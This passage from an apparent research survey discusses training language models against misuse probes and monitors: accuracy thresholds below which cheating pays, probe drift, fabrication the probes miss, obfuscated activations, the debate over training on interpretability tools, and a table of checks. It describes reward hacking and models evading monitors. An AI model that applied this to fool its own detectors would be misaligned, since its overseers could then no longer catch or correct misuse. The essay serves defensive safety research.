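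The researchers also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, but a 90% accurate monitor deducted 3 points nine times out of ten, leaving an average of 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 more for a correct solution, with a 10% chance of a mistaken 3-point penalty. At a 35% success rate, honest attempts averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, more than successful cheats did.

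On these figures, cheating yields more reward than not cheating once the monitor catches less than 75% of cheats. A model could push a real probe below that level by exploiting the pattern in its mistakes, but it can't do this to a monitor whose mistakes are random. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. A misuse probe's accuracy on recorded requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a reward.

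A probe can also become less reliable while the bad behaviour stays rare. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs. It prevented cheating in new runs, but the models' activations still changed enough to lower its scores by an average of 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale. A team that checked only the answers would have missed this problem.

Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented this shift, though some models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. In a medical chat task, combining this with a lower threshold and easier questions cut agreement with patients' wrong diagnoses by 22.4 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. In a biography-writing task, similar changes cut fabrication by only 9 points. The probe for that task had caught 68% of fabrications in its own training data but only about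 30% of those that appeared during the model's training.

Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but caused other damage. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness, 40% of runs produced models whose answers were almost all wrong.

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem closer to misuse. The researchers trained two small reasoning models to resist jailbreaks, with a reward for activations close to those of safe reasoning. A separate judge scored the safety of the text, and the reward was higher when this score agreed with the safety score from the activations. The researchers report that, on average, the safety of the reasoning improved by 82.1% over the original models and the safety of the final answers by 89.6%.

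The agreement term is 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the safety probabilities from the activations and the text, respectively. If the activations look safe (0.9) but the text looks harmful (0.1), the term is 0.2, so changing the activations alone brings less benefit. If a disguise raises both probabilities to 0.9, the term is 1. The reported improvements are in the models' reasoning and answers, so they don't establish that a misuse probe would still work after retraining.

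Drift can also lower a probe's performance during reinforcement learning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), training on a coding reward lowered a frozen probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe reached only 0.792. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that frozen probes still ranked examples well after training with verifiable rewards, but their original cutoff misclassified the average example of one class.

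Retraining puts the most pressure on the probe when the probe's score is part of the loss. In that case, the team should assume that the old probe is unreliable after retraining, even if a new one works.

### The argument over training on probes

Some writers would rule out all training on probes. The essay on monitors quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to understand how it produced that output. *goodfire and training on interpretability* applies this objection to Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, but leaves open whether the company's approach avoids the problem.

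Neel Nanda replies that all training uses proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what developers want. Human raters reward answers that look good to them, and models can learn to exploit their ratings too. He sees no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on activations. Activations may reveal things that are hard to judge from an answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected a test.

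Bronson Schoen, also quoted in the essay, objects that the two cases differ because a developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's written reasoning and activations, while one who trains on activations has nothing further back to examine. Schoen also expects developers to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes obfuscation, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

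Nanda answers that activations can support more than one kind of detector, so if linear probes stop working, non-linear ones may still work. But Nanda also says that misuse probes are the only important use of model internals that researchers have demonstrated so far. That weakens the case for training on a deployed misuse probe, since the training could stop the probe from working.

One compromise is to hold some detectors back from training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on a varied set of proxies and keeping others for evaluation. Nanda likewise suggests training against a frozen probe and fitting a new one afterwards. He worries more about methods that keep refitting the probe during training, because they might work better in the short term but teach the model to form activations that no probe can read easily.

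Training can also weaken detectors that a team holds back. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy on cheating fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges read text, so the figures don't apply directly to probes.

The most permissive position is to train with strong probes and constraints on the training. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of bad cases, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for departing from an honest original model, and separate monitoring. They doubt that all of these measures will work for frontier models, because larger models may need fewer examples to find a detector's mistakes and developers now train reasoning models with very weak penalties for departing from the original.

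Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic have suggested two ways to combine classifiers and models more closely, neither of which requires a probe-based reward. One is to use classifier signals while the model chooses its next words, which can change an answer without changing the weights. The other is to train models to resist attempts at obfuscation. This changes the weights, but the team doing the training could use attacks that people have labelled.

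The evidence favours using a probe that guards live traffic to find cases for people to label. This keeps much of the benefit without training the model to get a low score. A team that also wants a probe in the reward should use a different one from the probe it relies on in deployment. It should also run that probe on a frozen copy of the model, or drop flagged answers, rather than penalise the model's own activations.

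### What to check after each use

The checks in the table come on top of the refitting, threshold setting and red-teaming that any new version of the model needs.

| Use of the probe's results | What can go wrong | Can the team still trust the same probe? | Check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between finished models | A bad model passes by chance | Yes for live traffic, but not as proof that the chosen model is safe | Run a second test that played no part in the choice |
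| Collecting flagged conversations for people to label | The model learns to refuse only what the probe catches | Yes, though the remaining misuse may be harder to detect | Measure detection on harmful requests found without the probe |
| Labelling refusal data directly | The model learns the probe's mistakes | Only if independent labels confirm its detection rate | Have people relabel a random sample and judge the new model's answers without seeing scores |
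| Dropping flagged answers during reinforcement learning | The model rewords harmful answers | Only after checking the answers it didn't flag | Have people judge unflagged answers and count refusals of harmless requests |
| Rewarding low scores from a frozen copy | The model rewords harmful answers | Not until a new probe and human judgements agree with it | Have people judge the answers and fit a new probe to the trained model |
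| Rewarding low scores on the model's own activations | The model rewords answers or changes its activations | No | Do both of those checks, score the same text on the original model, and compare with a run that had no probe reward |
| Putting the score in the loss | The activations move directly away from what the probe detects | No | Do all the checks for a reward on the model's own activations, replace the probe, and test the model with a different kind of detector before release |
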